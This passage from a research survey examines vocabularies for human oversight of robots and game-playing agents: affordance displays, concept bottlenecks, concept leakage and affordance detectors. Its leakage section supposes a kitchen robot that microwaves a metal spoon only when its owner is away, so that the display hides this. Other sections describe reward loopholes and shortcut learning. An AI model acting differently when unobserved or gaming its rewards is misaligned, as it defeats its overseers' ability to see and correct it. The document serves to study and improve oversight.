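*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) describes a more recent system, X-OOHRI, which displays a robot's affordances on the objects themselves. The user wears a headset that overlays computer graphics on their view of the room. When they point at an object the robot can act on, a white circle appears. Selecting the object opens a menu of actions, such as moving, stacking or dusting it, and actions that are currently impossible appear in grey. The user can then drag a virtual copy of the object to where it should go. If the robot can't carry out the instruction, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach".

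The system works out these possibilities from descriptions of both the object and the robot, so they are affordances in the strict sense. GPT-5.1, an AI model that processes images and text, estimates properties such as an object's size and weight from pictures. The software then checks whether the object is within the robot's reach, fits in its gripper and is not too heavy.

Fourteen people aged 18 to 25 tried the system on household tasks, such as getting a book from behind a carton and having the floor vacuumed. All of them completed the tasks and agreed, slightly or strongly, that the system helped them understand what the robots could and couldn't do. Thirteen agreed that it helped them understand when to help. Half of them later recalled menu actions they had never used, so some had learned about the robots' abilities just by seeing the options.

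The study had no comparison group, so participants might have learned as much from a written list or a short demonstration. The robots were also virtual, and participants saw them only at the end of each task. The study measured understanding through participants' own ratings and what they could recall, but didn't test whether they could predict what a robot would do without intervention or notice that it was about to do something harmful.

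Wang and colleagues observed that participants talked about "the robot" even though the tasks involved more than one, and didn't distinguish between the abilities of different robots. This suggests a risk in attaching affordances to objects. A menu on a book shows that something can move it, but users may forget which robot can. That could be a serious mistake for an overseer if, for example, only one of two robots can reach the stove and therefore needs watching.

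The display can also mislead when the underlying descriptions are wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the AI model misjudged properties it couldn't see, such as the weight of an opaque bottle, and could mistake a fake book for a real one.

Red in X-OOHRI also means that an action is impossible, not that it is dangerous. If the kitchen robot can reach the microwave's start button, this kind of display would offer the action whether the spoon inside was metal or wooden. A designer could add a different colour for harmful actions, but the system would need a way to identify them. Users might also come to treat everything that isn't red as safe.

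### Stepping in before harm

People in most of these experiments had no unsafe act to stop. One partial exception is *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), in which five university students supervised agents that drove simulated vehicles or handled objects. The students saw the agent's predicted path and were told to take over only when it looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) tested understanding by having 34 people watch videos of agents learning and answer questions about how the agents learn.

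Unlike object labels and affordances, a predicted path shows what the agent is likely to do. This suits driving, where an overseer can often see from the path that a car is about to hit something. It is less useful when the danger depends on a property that the path doesn't reveal. For example, a robot's arm would follow the same path to a microwave's start button whether or not the spoon inside was metal.

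## Agents forced to decide through readable concepts

A display can describe a robot accurately and still leave out what the robot's decisions depend on. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by making the agent decide from readable terms alone. Researchers can also remove a term, retrain the agent and measure what changes. The most useful example for comparing vocabularies is from the video game Pong and used terms for objects and relations. The closest counterpart with affordance terms is from self-driving cars.

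### From objects to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) that play Atari games. Each decision goes through two bottlenecks:

screen → objects → relations → action

A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as kind, size, colour, and current and previous position. Fixed formulas then turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns by trial and error which action to take. After training, the researchers convert this network into a decision tree so that a person can follow each choice. In a skiing game, for example, one agent turned right because its horizontal distance from the left-hand flag was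 more than 15 pixels. A person can also guide a SCoBot by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions before training.

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine games, with 20 million frames of play per game and three runs from different random starting points. For comparison, they trained ordinary deep agents, which receive the screen's pixels. The SCoBots generally did about as well or better. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they averaged 17.2 and the deep agents averaged 16.4.

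The SCoBots had an easier task because their lists of objects came from the game's memory, not from a detector applied to the screen. The researchers also left out games that require finding a way through a maze, which they thought might need other kinds of information. Guidance lowered the average score in Boxing to 69.0, compared with 97.1 without it. The guided agents in that game had no terms for previous positions or speed, among others.

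### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball to a computer-controlled opponent. The decision tree of an unguided SCoBot showed that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of .996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also sometimes flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

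To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the normal game. The researchers then trained new SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These averaged 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. They never received the opponent's position, so they couldn't follow it. But they had also lost several other terms, such as colour, so this wasn't a test of removing a single relation.

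Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because the maps for the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were playing sensibly.

Delfosse and colleagues call the flaw previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents might use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later found the same flaw in an agent trained on a separate version of Pong. That agent received only six numbers, which gave the paddles' positions and the ball's position and speed.

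Another test uses an idle opponent, which stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. This should, if anything, make the game easier, but in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the scores of deep agents trained on the normal game fell from 16.0 in that game to −12.6 against the idle opponent. Agents trained against the idle opponent scored 18.1, so it was beatable. A few human players did badly at both versions, but no worse against the idle opponent (−12.2) than the normal one (−13.7).

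### Would affordance terms have exposed the flaw?

Nobody has tested what would have happened if the overseer's main term had been the affordance "can return the ball", so what follows is an inference. The paddle can reach the ball whether or not the opponent is visible, so the term would have been true in both versions of the game. In the normal game, a log would show that the agent could return the ball and usually did, with no hint that it was following the wrong paddle. After someone hid the opponent, the log would show the agent missing many balls it could have returned. This would reveal a fault only after the agent had started failing, and it would not reveal the cause.

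However, a list of relations alone would not have exposed the flaw either. In the normal game, the agent's paddle stays level with both the ball and the opponent, so an overseer reading the distances could not tell which one the agent was following. The decision tree showed which distance the agent used. So the bottleneck was much of the reason the flaw was found, and some of that benefit would carry over to a bottleneck made of affordances.

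An agent that had to decide from the terms "moving up would meet the ball" and "moving down would meet the ball" could not follow the opponent's paddle directly. But if a neural network trained on normal games computed those terms, it might estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The decision tree would then look faultless, because the shortcut would be hidden inside the affordance detector. A fixed formula that used only the ball's position and speed would avoid this.

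The object vocabulary also had the advantage of including things that shouldn't matter, such as the opponent's paddle. A designer who starts from what the agent needs to return the ball would probably leave that paddle out. This prevents the agent from relying on the paddle if it has to decide from those terms alone. But if the agent still receives the whole screen and the terms are only for the overseer's display, the agent could rely on the paddle and the display wouldn't show this. An overseer's display should therefore cover more than what a well-behaved agent would use.

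### Object terms don't prevent shortcuts

Object terms helped people find the shortcut but didn't stop agents from learning it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on normal Pong with six kinds of input, then changed the opponent. Four of the inputs were pictures with the background removed. Another was a list of numbers describing the objects' properties, similar to the output of a SCoBot's first step.

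| Input | Normal opponent | Idle opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects' own pixels, no background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by kind of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate picture for each kind of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents with the most readable input did worst. Blüml and colleagues think the pictures helped because their image-processing network gives weight to objects that are close together, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when it matters. In a list of numbers, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that describing a scene as objects does not break the correlation between paddle and ball. It proposes that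 agents learn which features cause which.

The problem also appears in games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on changed versions of 17 games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while avoiding monkeys and coconuts. When the researchers removed both, the scores of all six kinds of deep agent fell from thousands of points to fewer than 100. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at about 20%, but still failed at some of the changed games. Most human players did better on the versions meant to be easier.

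This gives overseers a reason to change the agent's surroundings as well as read the terms it uses. The idle opponent has become a standard test of this kind, and *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of Atari games for research, includes it.

A bottleneck also lets researchers change the values of an agent's concepts without changing its environment. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of agents that decided through concepts such as a teammate's orientation, then overwrote one concept's value at a time and measured how much performance suffered. In a game of capture the flag, one agent did worse only when the altered concept concerned its home flag or an attacking opponent, which identified it as a defender. The same method revealed "lazy" agents that left the work to their teammates. In these experiments, terms for objects and their properties did provide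 evidence about what agents tend to do, because overwriting the values showed which terms each agent's behaviour depended on.

### Writing goals in terms of objects

Designers can also use SCoBots' relations to tell an agent what to do, by basing extra rewards on them. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded an untrained agent for keeping its paddle near the ball. It then made a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with every 2,200 for random play. Agents trained with this reward also didn't rely on the opponent's paddle.

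Rewards written this way can have loopholes. In the skiing game, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, so the researchers rewarded the agent for getting close to both flags. Closeness was easy to calculate, but it didn't measure whether the agent passed through, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. The researchers had to add a reward for speed. The guided agents then averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance (higher is better, and a human reference score is −4,336).

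An affordance term might not have helped. An agent that has stopped between the flags can still ski on, so a reward for keeping that possibility open could also encourage it to stay there. The missing part was what the agent should do. This supports including an action or a result in a rule, as well as the circumstances around it.

### Affordances for driving

Engineers have tried a more action-oriented vocabulary in cars. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) used a neural network to estimate 13 quantities, which they called affordance indicators. They wanted a middle way between reconstructing the whole scene, including much that didn't affect the driving, and going straight from an image to a steering command. Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018) used six such indicators in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*.

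| System | Quantities |
|---|---|
| *DeepDriving*, at all times | angle between the car and the road |
| *DeepDriving*, when in a lane | distances to four lane markings; distances to the cars ahead in the left, current and right lanes |
| *DeepDriving*, when crossing a marking | distances to three lane markings; distances to the cars ahead in the two lanes |
| *Conditional Affordance Learning* | angle to the road; distance from the centre line; distance to the car ahead; speed limit; whether a light is red; whether the car must stop for a hazard |

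Simple formulas turn these quantities into commands. In *DeepDriving*, the steering command is

steer = C (θ − x / w)

where θ is the angle between the car and the road, x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, w is the width of the road, and C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. The command is zero when the car is centred and parallel to the road. The target speed behind another car is

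v = v_max (1 − e^(−c·g/v_max − d))

where g is the gap to the car ahead, v_max is the highest speed allowed, and c and d are constants. If we take v_max = 20 metres per second, c = 1 and d = 0, the target is 12.6 metres per second for a gap of 20 metres and 4.4 for a gap of 5 metres.

Sauer and colleagues' controller gives priority to stopping for a hazard, then for a red light. Otherwise it slows down if the car is over the speed limit, follows any car ahead, or cruises. A navigation command, such as "turn left at the next junction", determines which route the network's estimates refer to.

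*DeepDriving* trained a system on 12 hours of human driving in a racing game, and the system could then drive in varied virtual environments. A version trained to estimate the distance to other cars also worked on real road images. Sauer and colleagues reported that their system navigated up to 68% better than earlier learning systems in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a handful of readable numbers was enough to drive a car in a simulator. Neither project tested whether the numbers helped a person spot an unsafe car.

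Most of these quantities aren't affordances in the strict sense. Distance to the car ahead, for example, is a relation between two vehicles, and what a vehicle can safely do at that distance also depends on its brakes. A lorry with worn brakes and a sports car would have the same reading if each were 20 metres behind the car ahead. "Must stop for a hazard" is closer to an affordance because it ties the circumstances to an action. So the driving results are better evidence for choosing relations that matter to the next action than for replacing relations with affordances.

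A short list also has gaps. *DeepDriving*'s 13 quantities don't include pedestrians, so an overseer reading them could not tell that a child was standing in the road. Sauer and colleagues' hazard term covers pedestrians, but an overseer who sees only "yes" can't tell what the hazard is, or whether the network has mistaken a shadow for a person.

More recent systems often mix the two vocabularies. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation before it plans the car's path. The explanation links a driving decision, such as yielding, to the things in the scene that led to it, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. This gives an overseer both the intended action and the objects to check. But the text isn't a true bottleneck, because the planned path can fail to match it. NVIDIA trained the model further to make the two match more often.

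### Who labels the concepts?

An agent with a bottleneck needs examples of the correct concept values. Delfosse and colleagues could read object positions from the game's memory, and *DeepDriving*'s racing game could supply exact distances, but a household robot has no such source. If a person labeled the frames instead, at ten seconds each, 20 million frames would take more than six years of nonstop work.

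Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, found a way to use far fewer labels. Their method alternates between learning the concepts and learning to act. A beginner sees different situations from an expert, so labelling everything at the start would miss those that appear only as the agent improves. The method also skips many frames at random, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Finally, it trains several concept detectors and asks for labels where they disagree most. For concepts that are categories, the disagreement in situation s is

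α(s) = 1 − (share of detectors that give the most common answer)

If three of five detectors label a spoon as metal and two as wooden, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and the method uses its labels elsewhere.

This method needed 500 or fewer labels in three simple environments and 5,000 or fewer in two more complex ones, with no loss of performance. At ten seconds each, 5,000 labels would take a person about 14 hours. But the labels in these tests came from the games' own code or memory, so they were more accurate than a tired person's would be. The researchers also tried using GPT-4o, an AI model that can process images, as the labeller, and it worked well in some environments but not in others.

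Most of *LICORICE*'s concepts describe objects and their properties, but in two of the simple environments, four affordance concepts record whether the agent can move in each direction. The games' code supplied both kinds of label, so the tests don't measure which kind takes a person more work. Affordance labels probably take more work in most cases, since they depend on the robot's body as well as on the object. But a robot can label some affordances itself by trying an action and recording whether it worked. This is reasonable for lifting a cup, but not for testing whether a spoon causes sparks. The negative affordances that overseers care about most are therefore among the hardest to label by experiment, except in a simulator.

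### Leakage

Even well-labelled concepts can leak, meaning that their values carry information their names don't suggest. Suppose the kitchen robot's detector gives "metal in microwave" a value between 0 and 1, and the display rounds this to "yes" or "no". The robot's training rewards it for hot potatoes, and its owner interrupts it whenever she sees it switch on a microwave with metal inside. The robot has no concept for whether she is in the room. Training might then produce these values:

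| Situation | Value of "metal in microwave" | Display | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden spoon | 0.02 | no | presses start |
| Metal spoon, owner in the room | 0.90 | yes | waits |
| Metal spoon, owner away | 0.98 | yes | presses start |

The display is correct every time, but it doesn't show why the robot behaves differently when its owner leaves. Correcting the concept could even make the robot's behavior worse. If the owner changed 0.90 to 1 to make sure the robot had detected the metal, it would act as though she were away.

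The Pong shortcut is a different problem. The value labeled as the opponent's height did accurately represent that height, but the agent used it as a clue to something else. A person could find that shortcut by reading the decision tree, but would have to examine the exact values to find the robot's hidden signal.

One cause of leakage is training both parts of the agent together. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier method that minimizes

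L = L_RL + λ L_C

where L_RL measures how badly the agent does at its task, L_C measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much those errors count. If λ is small, the detector can reduce the total by distorting a concept slightly to pass on useful information. *LICORICE* trains the detector on labels alone and then freezes it while the agent learns to act, which removes that incentive. Unrounded values may still happen to carry extra information, so it is also worth rounding them before the agent uses them.

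Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures of leakage. One measures the extra information that concepts carry about the final answer, and the other measures the extra information they carry about each other. Both predicted well how a model would respond when someone corrected its concepts. The researchers also found substantial leakage in models that represent each concept with a list of numbers, whatever settings they used. This suggests that an overseer should test whether corrections have the expected effect before relying on them.

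It isn't clear whether object labels or affordances leak more, and there seems to be no direct comparison. An agent has more to gain from leakage when its vocabulary leaves out information the agent needs. Bare object labels leave out a lot, so they might leak more than a well-chosen set of affordances. But affordances are often matters of degree, such as how likely a spoon is to cause sparks, and rounding them would discard information the overseer wants. Affordances are also harder to check than object labels. A person can see whether a spoon is metal, but can't easily tell whether its chance of causing sparks should be 0.90 or 0.98.

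## How well machines detect affordances

An oversight term is useful only if people or software can detect when it applies. People won't label every scene in a home by hand, so software has to infer from the robot's camera what that particular robot could do. Roboticists have built many affordance detectors, mainly to help robots act. These detectors could also supply the information on an overseer's display, but some errors that do little harm when a robot relies on the detector can be dangerous when an overseer does.

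### Labelled images, videos and language models

One approach is to label regions of an image by the action they allow. Do, Nguyen and Reid (2017), in *AffordanceNet*, trained a neural network with two branches. One branch finds and names the objects, and the other labels each pixel of an object with its most probable affordance. The network took 150 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a working robot. *Scene Understanding for Autonomous Manipulation with Deep Learning* (2019) reports that AffordanceNet scored 73.35 out of 100 on a set of cluttered scenes with nine affordances. On those scenes, methods that included an object detector did significantly better than networks that predicted affordances alone.

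Labeling each pixel with one affordance may be enough for a robot that has to pick up a spoon. An overseer relying on those labels would see that the handle is for grasping, but not that the spoon could cause sparks.

Machines can also learn affordances from videos of people. The method in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (2023) learns where a hand touches an object and which way the hand then moves. For the lid of a pan, it would predict contact at the handle and then upward movement. *AFUN* (2026) also predicts contact and the movement after it, but does poorly on spray bottles and sun visors because its training data contains nothing similar. Its developers warn that it isn't a safety system, and that a physical robot also needs human supervision, limits on force and an emergency stop. Even a correct prediction of where to touch an object doesn't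 ensure that a given robot can carry out the movement, as the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out.

Another drawback for overseers is that videos show what people choose to do. People seldom film themselves microwaving a spoon, for example, so a detector trained on videos probably gets few examples of negative affordances.

A more recent approach uses vision-language models, which process both images and text. An early system, SayCan, used a language model to write plans but restricted them using affordances the robot had learned, as Sattigeri notes in *GroundBench* (2026). Vision-language models can now list the affordances themselves.

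### From a camera frame to a map

*Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind. About once a second, the system sends a vision-language model a frame from the robot's camera and a short description of the robot. One robot is a cylinder half a metre tall that can scoop up anything lighter than a kilogram and no wider than 30 centimetres. The model returns a list of affordances and the objects that offer each one.

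A second program, GroundingDINO, then finds each named object in that frame and in frames from half a second before and after. By combining these positions with a record of the robot's own movement, the system calculates where the object is in the room. Each entry in the resulting map has the form

⟨object, affordance, location⟩

The model may call the same thing a cup in one frame and a mug in the next, so the last step merges nearby entries whose names score above 0.45 for similarity, where 1 means identical. This removes duplicates from the map, but such a low threshold could also merge a metal spoon with a wooden one lying beside it.

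The pipeline is also slow. Each call to the vision-language model took three to ten seconds, so a robot could press a button before the affordance appeared on anyone's screen.

### Affordances inside a robot's controller

Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *AffordanceVLA*, made affordance prediction part of the controller itself. They started from Pi0, a model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Their version first makes three predictions about the task:

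| Output | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Which object | a compressed image of the object to handle |
| Where on it | a heatmap of the places to touch |
| How | the object's three-dimensional shape, and ten numbers for its rotation, size and position |

They trained these outputs on 8.8 million examples, then trained the whole system on robot data with more than 100,000 affordance labels added by software. The next table compares the system with Pi0 and with Pi0.5, a newer model that doesn't have these three outputs. The first four tests are simulated, and LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera position and instruction wording.

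| Test | Pi0 | AffordanceVLA | Pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, success rate | 94.4% | 95.8% | not reported |
| CALVIN, instructions completed in a row (out of 5) | 3.84 | 4.33 | not reported |
| RoboCasa kitchen tasks, success rate | 62.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus, success rate | 45.5% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| Real robot, basic tasks | 70.8% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Real robot, complex tasks | 44.8% | 82.9% | not reported |

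Predicting affordances clearly helped Pi0. Extra robot data explains little of the gain, because Pi0 trained on the same data without affordances completed only 3.93 CALVIN instructions in a row on average. But Pi0.5 performed much better under changed conditions, so a robot can also become more reliable by other means.

The heatmap could help an overseer: if it lit up over the microwave's start button, that would be an early sign that the robot was about to press it. However, the outputs cover only the current task. In one test, the real robot started from the same view of a drawer and was told either to pick something up or to close the drawer. It succeeded in 87% of the pick-up trials and 100% of the closing trials, compared with 47% and 40% for Pi0. Because the heatmap changes with the instruction and contains no information about sparks, it is closer to a forecast of the next action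 than to a list of everything the robot could do.

The outputs aren't a concept bottleneck either, because the part of the system that produces movements also receives general information about the image and instruction. The robot can therefore move in a way that doesn't match its heatmap. Yu and colleagues added random errors to the affordance signals during training to help the controller cope with mistakes, which raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 61.3% to 62.9%. But the better a controller compensates for a wrong heatmap, the less an overseer can infer from the heatmap about what the robot will do.

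### Possible but inadvisable

Most affordance detectors treat an empty chair and a chair with someone's purse on it alike, since a person could sit on either. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Act Properly*, collected labels that capture the difference. They used about 10,000 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and three actions: sitting, running and grasping. Each pair of an object and an action received one of seven labels:

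- the action is fine
- the action is never possible with this kind of object, such as grasping the sky
- the object no longer works properly
- something is physically in the way
- the action would be socially awkward
- the action is strictly forbidden
- the action would hurt someone

The last five are exceptions, where the action usually suits this kind of object but not this particular one. For each exception, annotators wrote one sentence giving the reason and another predicting what would happen if someone did it anyway. For grasping a purse that a woman is holding, the reason might be that one can't take other people's property, and the consequence that one could go to jail. The dataset has nearly 38,000 reasons and as many consequences. An overseer's warning could include the action, the objection to it and the likely result.

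Exceptions were common. They made up 23% of objects of a kind that people normally sit on, compared with 42% for running and 13% for grasping.

Chuang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the seven labels. The simplest looked up actions by object name, so it treated every chair as a place to sit. Their own model also used the image and passed information between objects that touch, so a purse could affect the prediction for the chair beneath it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven labels, first when the researchers supplied the correct objects and then when software had to find them.

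| Method | Sitting | Running | Grasping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, correct objects supplied | 28.1% | 28.4% | 25.3% |
| Full model, correct objects supplied | 46.1% | 45.2% | 31.0% |
| Lookup table, software finds objects | 9.8% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| Full model, software finds objects | 16.2% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

The software is old, and current models would presumably do much better. But even with better software, the lookup table never predicts an exception, so it can be right about at most two of the seven labels, which limits its average to 28.6%. With the correct objects supplied, it was already close to that for sitting and running. An overseer who has only object labels and a list of their usual uses will likewise miss every exception, however accurate the labels are.

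Object names still helped as part of a fuller description. For sitting, the full model's accuracy fell from 46.1% to 34.1% without the names, but only to 42.4% without the close-up image features of each object.

Later benchmarks test parts of this problem. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) pairs each request with two images, one in which it is safe and one in which it isn't, and includes household tasks such as heating things and switching them on. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses first-person video to test whether a model can pick which of five behaviours would be sensible given social norms, with "none" as a valid answer. *ADAPT* (2026) tests planning in simulated homes when the instruction leaves out a constraint on what is possible. Its developers warn that a robot using their method without further safeguards could become too cautious or delay actions inappropriately.

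*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,000 questions, of which 718 concern affordances that are misleading or that depend on the time, the culture or the individual. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered 18% of all the questions exactly right, while people scored between 81% and 85%. That model is now well out of date, so the gap may have changed.

People can also find it hard to separate what is possible from what is proper. In *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which of 15 actions a person could take with objects mentioned in sentences. Some wondered whether "throw" should apply to kittens. After training, the annotators' agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three people without the training chose the right answer 88% of the time. Anyone labelling data for an overseer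 should record whether a robot could perform an action separately from whether it is allowed to.

### Comparison with object detection

No study seems to have measured object and affordance detection on the same images with the same score, so it is unclear how much harder affordances are to detect. *Afford-X* (2025) reports mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, of 60.7% and 67.3% on two sets of images. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary object-detection scores because the system had to find objects that suited a task. In one case, it correctly picked out hollowed-out green peppers as containers, where an ordinary detector would only have labelled them as peppers.

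*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested models on both properties and affordances, but labeled the two differently. Two annotators judged each property of the object in each image. For affordances, one annotator listed up to three common actions for each kind of object. An intact chair and a broken one therefore have the same affordances in this dataset, and a model that recognized the chair could answer without checking its condition.

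Chuang and colleagues' results come closer to a comparison. For sitting, both the lookup table and the full model lost about 65% of their accuracy when software had to find the objects. Both methods start from the detected objects, so a mistake about an object usually causes a mistake about what it affords.

Sattigeri's experiment suggests that models may get less from the image than one would hope. Three OpenAI models had to choose the right action for a part of an object, such as pushing a button or pulling a door. The 19 objects included a dishwasher and a keyboard.

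| Information supplied with the image | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| Name of the object and location of the part | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| Names of the object and the part | 74% | 68% | 68% |

Always giving the most common action would have scored 53%. Supplying the part's exact location without its name never led to a higher score. In the conditions where GPT-5 had the part's name, removing the image did not lower its score, apparently because it could infer the action from the name, such as pushing for a button.

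GPT-5's answers depended on which part the question named. When Sattigeri asked about a different part of the same object, the model gave the right action for that part 86% of the time. But "can push" adds nothing to the label "button". The affordances worth detecting are those an object's name doesn't settle, such as whether this button is jammed or this spoon will spark. The experiment used only 19 objects, so it can't show how often such cases arise in an ordinary home.

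### What changes with the body

Most affordance labels describe what a person could do. In *ART*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how well such labels fit a robot with a two-fingered gripper, using 2,137 objects and four kinds of action: grasping, pushing, dragging and leaning. For each object and action, people marked where they would make contact, and simulated trials showed which contacts worked for the robot. The overlap between the two labels (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered) was just above 0.3 at best, and below 0.2 for the contacts that suited the robot most.

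A real robot succeeded in 58.3% of its attempts when it used the human labels directly, and in 86.5% after a neural network had adapted the labels to its gripper. The human labels generally covered too much of the object. An overseer's display based on them would therefore show contacts that the gripper can't use, and might leave out some that only a gripper can use.

In *Embodiment Matters*, a master's thesis, Wright (2025) compared where people and robots held objects in videos. People mostly held mugs by the handle and bottles near the bottom, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper held mugs by the rim and bottles near the top. Another robot, with a claw, held mugs by the body. People and the two-fingered robot held bowls, knives and scissors in much the same places. Wright then trained models to predict the point of contact. Including whether a hand or a gripper was involved in the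 model's input reduced the average error from 0.272 to 0.217 of the image size, a 20% reduction, although the thesis gives 25%. No version of the model worked well for the claw until it was given a few examples.

A small change in a robot's body can make a detector miss most of what the robot can do. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) simulated the same robot arm with two grippers that open to 85 and 140 millimetres. Only the wider one can close around a large mug or a coffee can. They trained one detector on each gripper's successes and failures, then tested each detector on the other gripper.

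When the detector trained on the narrow gripper marked a point on an object's surface as a place where the wide gripper could close around the object, it was right 99.45% of the time. But it found only 26.67% of such points. The detector trained on the wide gripper found 63.34% of the suitable points for the narrow one. Yaseen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a gripper that can't perform an action provides no successful examples to learn from.

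Upgrading a robot creates a serious problem for overseers, because it adds abilities that the old detector wasn't trained to recognize. An owner who fits a wider gripper might see almost no change on the detector's display, although the robot could now pick up a pan of hot oil. Sharkey and colleagues advise auditing an AI system whenever its affordances change. That audit should also cover the software that detects them.

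### Few false alarms, many misses

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the vision-language models in their pipeline. They described six robots without a human form, each built for one action: scooping, pushing, picking up, lifting, cutting or collecting. They also described a humanoid robot for comparison. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the latest available in September 2025, and the test used 774 labelled instances of 100 objects. The score was

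F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of affordances that a model listed correctly, FP the number it listed wrongly (false positives), and FN the number it missed (false negatives). A perfect score is 1. The best average for the six robots was 0.5, from Gemini. Adding a simple description of the task raised average scores by between 0.03 and 0.1 on the real-world videos.

In general, the models listed few false affordances but missed many. They missed more when the action was unusual or used a tool in an unfamiliar way. False positives were more common in two cases. GPT-5 and Claude listed objects on the floor as liftable by a robot that could lift only things above its own body. All three models also tended to overestimate what the cutting robot could cut. Its description limited it to paper, plastic and wood, but the models' lists included a golf ball and a screwdriver.

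The scoring partly explains some of the misses for the humanoid robot. The models often suggested throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a soft toy, which a humanoid could do, but the researchers scored only pushing, picking up and lifting. An overseer might have found the extra suggestions useful.

Jones and colleagues see the low rate of false positives as good for safety. A robot that chooses its actions from the list will seldom attempt something it can't do, and an incomplete list only means that it does less than it could. They see the missed affordances as a problem mainly because the robot would be less useful and would miss chances to work with other robots.

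A missed affordance is worse for an overseer than a false one. Suppose someone might ask about 100 actions in a kitchen, and the robot can do 40 of them. The numbers in this table are invented, but they give an F1 of 0.5, the same as Gemini's average.

| | Robot can do it | Robot can't do it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector lists it | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Detector doesn't list it | 26 | 58 | 84 |
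| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A robot that chooses only from the list has 16 options, and just two of them will fail. An overseer who reads the same list will believe that the robot can do 16 things when it can do 40. If 10 of those 40 actions would be harmful, and the detector misses harmful actions as often as others, six or seven of them won't appear on the display. The number could be higher, because many dangerous actions are unusual. These misses would be hard to see from overall accuracy, since the detector is right about 72 of the 100 actions.

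The safety benefit depends on the robot being unable to act outside the list of possible actions. But many robots choose their movements with a separate neural network, such as Pi0. Leaving "can switch on the microwave" off an overseer's screen doesn't stop such a robot from pressing the button.

For monitoring, it would be better to accept more false alarms. Suppose the detector could be set to list 36 of the 40 possible actions, along with 30 of the 60 impossible ones. The overseer would then expect to miss only one of the 10 harmful actions. Checking 66 entries would be tiring, but the display could show only those that might do harm.

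Combining several models might also help, but probably only modestly, because they are likely to miss many of the same actions. All three models learned from data that mostly shows people, and Jones and colleagues attribute many of the errors to such data. If the models' errors were independent and each model missed 65% of the possible actions, only 27% would be missed by all three, or 11 of the 40.

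Marking the list as incomplete matters more when a detector misses this many possible actions. In the example above, the robot can do 26 of the 84 unlisted actions, so an overseer who assumed every unlisted action was impossible would be wrong about almost a third of them.

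## Describing what a network's internal features respond to or cause

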